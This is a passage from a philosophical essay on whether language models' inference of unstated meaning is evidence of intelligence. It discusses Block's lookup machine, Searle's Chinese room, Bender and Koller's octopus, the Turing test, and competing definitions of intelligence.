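This machine would respond suitably when the judge hinted at something or cancelled an implied meaning, because a programmer had already written a reply to that exact exchange. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

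Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, though the system needn't work the way humans do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its answers about this morning's news might reveal this, since the programmers couldn't have foreseen those events. But Block points out that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of recent events.

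The obvious reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out the machine's physical limits in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). In a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports that a memorising machine could converse for at most a few seconds.

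Block answers that he only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a definition. An imaginary counterexample is enough to refute the claim that "intelligent" means "able to respond sensibly". He is right about the definition. But someone assessing a real chatbot wants the best explanation of its answers, and a method that wouldn't fit in the universe can't be that explanation. A model with ten trillion (10¹³) adjustable numbers has far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

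*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this point into a measure. It compares the number of cases a system can handle with the storage it needs:

intelligence density = log₂(number of cases) ÷ bits of storage

A table of 1,024 ten-bit replies takes up 10,240 bits, so its density is 10 ÷ 10,240, or about 0.001. A table of 1,048,576 such replies has a density of 20 ÷ 10,485,760, or about 0.000002. The density of a short program that adds numbers rises as we count more sums, because the program stays the same size. Block's machine would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, so its density would be practically zero however well it talked.

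Block also suggests a more practical machine, closer to what sceptics think language models do. It would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and would be meant to do only as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. Physics doesn't rule out such a machine. Beckmann and Queloz describe a modern version of this suspicion, that models rely on a broad collection of rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. They argue that research on models' internal structure has made this picture "increasingly untenable". That seems right about models in general, since such a collection wouldn't contain the unstated step through Texas. But models also use rules of thumb, so finding real structure behind one ability doesn't show that there is any behind another. New minimal pairs are still the most direct test for a particular kind of hint.

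### Matching people's results by other means

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection using existing systems. They warn against the *ascription fallacy*, which is concluding that a system works in a humanlike way because its results are humanlike. Their framework, LAPITHS, checks a system's inner workings against psychological theory and tests whether other systems can get the same results.

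They apply it to Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. One of the experiments is a game in which a player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, either of whom may give treasure, with chances that change gradually during the game.

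Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models information about how the game pays out, without training them on anyone's choices. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the choices people made. The last column of the table converts the published scores back into a typical probability.

| System | Score (lower is better) | Probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
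| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the five | 0.54 | 58% |
| A psychological model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards withheld | 0.67 | 51% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

One ordinary model nearly matched Centaur, but the other four did significantly worse, and the advantage over guessing almost disappeared when the researchers withheld information about the rewards in the current round. The comparison systems were also large language models, so they may share whatever abilities Centaur has. A close match from a much simpler program would have been stronger evidence that the result doesn't require those abilities.

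The check of Centaur's inner workings does not measure intelligence. Centaur scores 0.17 out of 1 for structure, partly because its memory lacks the human limit of three or four items. That is a flaw in Centaur as a theory of how people think, but it no more shows a lack of intelligence than the Martians' unusual minds would. LAPITHS therefore gives us a good reason not to assume that a model understands hints the way we do, but it leaves open whether the model infers what they mean.

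### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could behave perfectly and still not understand. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to software by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about things a story left out. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In a second version, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether he ate it, people answer "no" for the first version and "yes" for the second. Schank's programs could do the same by using stored information about restaurants.

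Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he passes back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't know the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

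According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

The man in Searle's Chinese room would say no if we asked him in English whether he understood the story. If we asked in Chinese, the rules would produce a fluent yes, with reasons. Searle trusts the English answer because he thinks the Chinese one is only symbols produced by rules, but that assumes what he set out to prove. He makes the same complaint about his opponents, who he says simply insist that the system must understand, and it seems fair against both sides.

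The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that weakens the original argument. If each of a person's neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese, the person might still understand English. The parts' failure to understand something is therefore weak evidence that the whole doesn't understand it.

The size of the program matters too. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the imagined program would be many orders of magnitude grander than any that existed. To run a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers by hand, the man would need about 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation a second, the first token would take him about 4,400 years. Few people can have reliable intuitions about whether a process like that understands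 anything.

Another reply is that a language model does more than match shapes, because it has learned internal structure that corresponds to things in the world. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that language models "fatally" undermine Searle's argument. It is hard to see how they could, since the man in the room could carry out the model's calculations too, and Searle says his argument applies to any formal principles a programmer might choose. Evidence of internal structure counts against the view that models only match surface patterns, but Searle's objection would still apply even if we had a complete map of the model.

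Searle also accepts that a program could infer unstated meaning, changing its answer about whether the customer ate the hamburger when the hamburger is good, but he denies that this is enough for understanding.

Intelligence is also separate from consciousness, which is the capacity to experience anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who, unlike Searle, don't link understanding to consciousness can hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog but understands no language.

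### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument specifically about systems trained on text. In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen an island, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders.

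The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, congratulating her is an adequate reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that no system can learn this relation from the words alone.

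Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus story has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller would attribute this advice to the large amount of text about bears that the chatbots were trained on. Many models now also learn from more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that process images, take actions, observe the effects and adapt. Such systems are less like the octopus, whose only source of information was the cable.

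The octopus story is also a weaker objection to inferring implicatures than to knowing what words refer to. From enough messages, the octopus could learn that "I have to work" can decline an invitation, and that it no longer does if the speaker adds that she can leave early. It could learn this without ever having seen anyone work. Unspoken conditions are harder for it because they depend on facts about things like cars and sofas, and it would know only the facts that somebody had mentioned.

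### Dennett's test of prediction

Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For example, we predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and can see our threats.

Searle thinks this attributes understanding too easily. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but nobody means it literally. Dennett's defenders can answer that we don't need to say the door knows anything, since one sentence about its sensor is enough to predict everything it does. But a user couldn't predict that a chatbot will warn her about Monday from any description of its inner workings that she could follow.

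For language models, Dennett's standard works best when applied to one belief at a time. Someone who assumed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the car in mind when it answered the car-wash question would have wrongly predicted "drive", but assuming it knew that a car has to be present to be washed would have correctly predicted its answer to the follow-up question. The standard's weakness is that it would credit Block's machine with Aunt Bertha's opinions, because imagining her would be an excellent way to predict its replies. Those who find that unacceptable need to add a condition on how a system produces its replies.

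### What different definitions imply

Whether inferring unstated meaning shows intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and must identify the person.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 rounds of this game, each up to five minutes long, with students and paid online participants. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time when its instructions told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't pretend to know much. With only a basic instruction to pass as human, it was picked 36% of the time. Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time, partly because some thought an AI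 would never be so rude.

GPT-4.5 produced both results, so the difference between them can't come from a difference in how well the model infers what people mean. It probably comes mostly from style. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their more reliable reasons for calling someone human was that the person didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

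Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing cared less about what intelligence is than about whether we would take a machine to be intelligent. He adds that there is no single Turing test, because a friendly chat with an ordinary person is much easier to pass than an expert's aggressive probing. Reading intent helps in both, since a machine that missed every hint would soon seem odd, but only an expert is likely to mention a broken heater to see whether the machine mistakenly offers to turn it on.

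The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a broader definition in 2007, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in environment μ, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 in a three-bit environment and 0.4 in a five-bit one gets a combined 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/32, or 0.1125. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

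Reading intent well counts toward intelligence under this definition because many goals involve other people. But the formula, taken literally, gives it almost no weight, because a program that simulates a human being would be extremely long and each extra bit halves the weight. The verbal definition is more useful here. Under it, a model gets credit for every kind of situation in which grasping what people want helps it succeed, and its performance where there is nobody to interpret also counts.

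The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objected in 2019 that definitions like this reward skill that a developer can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, whereas a child might hear 100 million words by her early teens. Even if both understand hints equally well, the child learned this from far less language, though she has also had a body, parents and an evolutionary history. A tester could make a fairer comparison after the model is trained by counting how many conversations it and a visiting cousin each need to understand a private family phrase like "the kettle looks lonely".

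| Definition | What a model that reads intent well has shown | Block's machine, if it existed |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | It has one of the skills needed to pass as human | Would pass |
| Legg and Hutter | It can succeed in one important family of environments | Would do as well as a person in any conversation |
| Chollet | Little, until we know how quickly it learns a new kind of hint | Would score almost nothing, because it never learns |
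| Intelligence density | Something, if it handles far more cases than it could store | Would score almost nothing |

The definitions differ most on Block's machine, because Turing's and Legg and Hutter's depend only on results. They differ less on real models. Under all four, inferring intent would be some evidence of intelligence if the model can do it in situations its training didn't cover.

### Whether intelligence requires it

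Intelligence doesn't seem to require inferring unstated meaning. A crow that bends a straw to reach food is solving a problem without interpreting anyone. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, using abilities that tests of how well a model reads prompts don't measure. In a formal proof, the definitions are explicit, and a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from them. But someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash usually doesn't mention that the car needs to be there. A highly capable model can therefore still recommend walking, as some have.

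Inferring unstated meaning is also not sufficient for intelligence. The spelling corrector that changed "acress" to "actress" meets the definition of inference, but nobody would call it intelligent, because it does this for one narrow purpose and can't use the result for anything else.

Inferring unstated meaning can still be evidence of intelligence, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The evidence is stronger the more widely the model can do it. A model that handles typing errors, hints, unspoken conditions and incomplete requests, including new ones, has to combine many sorts of knowledge for many purposes. The corrector's narrow success gives us no reason to expect any of these abilities.

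### A profile of abilities

Some researchers treat intelligence as a profile of separate abilities instead of seeking an overall verdict. Da Pelo and colleagues take their profile from a long-established theory of human mental abilities. They give Centaur full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and none for vision or for senses and movement. Senses and movement make up half of the total, so Centaur's overall score for generality is only 0.37. If all five areas counted equally, it would be 0.6. The total therefore depends heavily on the choice of weights, even though Centaur's abilities are the same in both cases.

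The usual defence of a single score is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can learn something about an applicant's reasoning from a vocabulary test. This is partly true of models too, since newer and larger ones are better at most things, but there are exceptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite outscored the larger and later Gemini 2.5 Pro on the car-wash question.

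A profile of a model's abilities would include several separate scores for reading intent. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an unspoken condition in Li and colleagues' matched pairs, but it passed only about half of Labelbox's simulated phone tasks. Someone choosing a model to manage her calendar should look at how it handles incomplete requests, because she will learn little about that from its score on irony.
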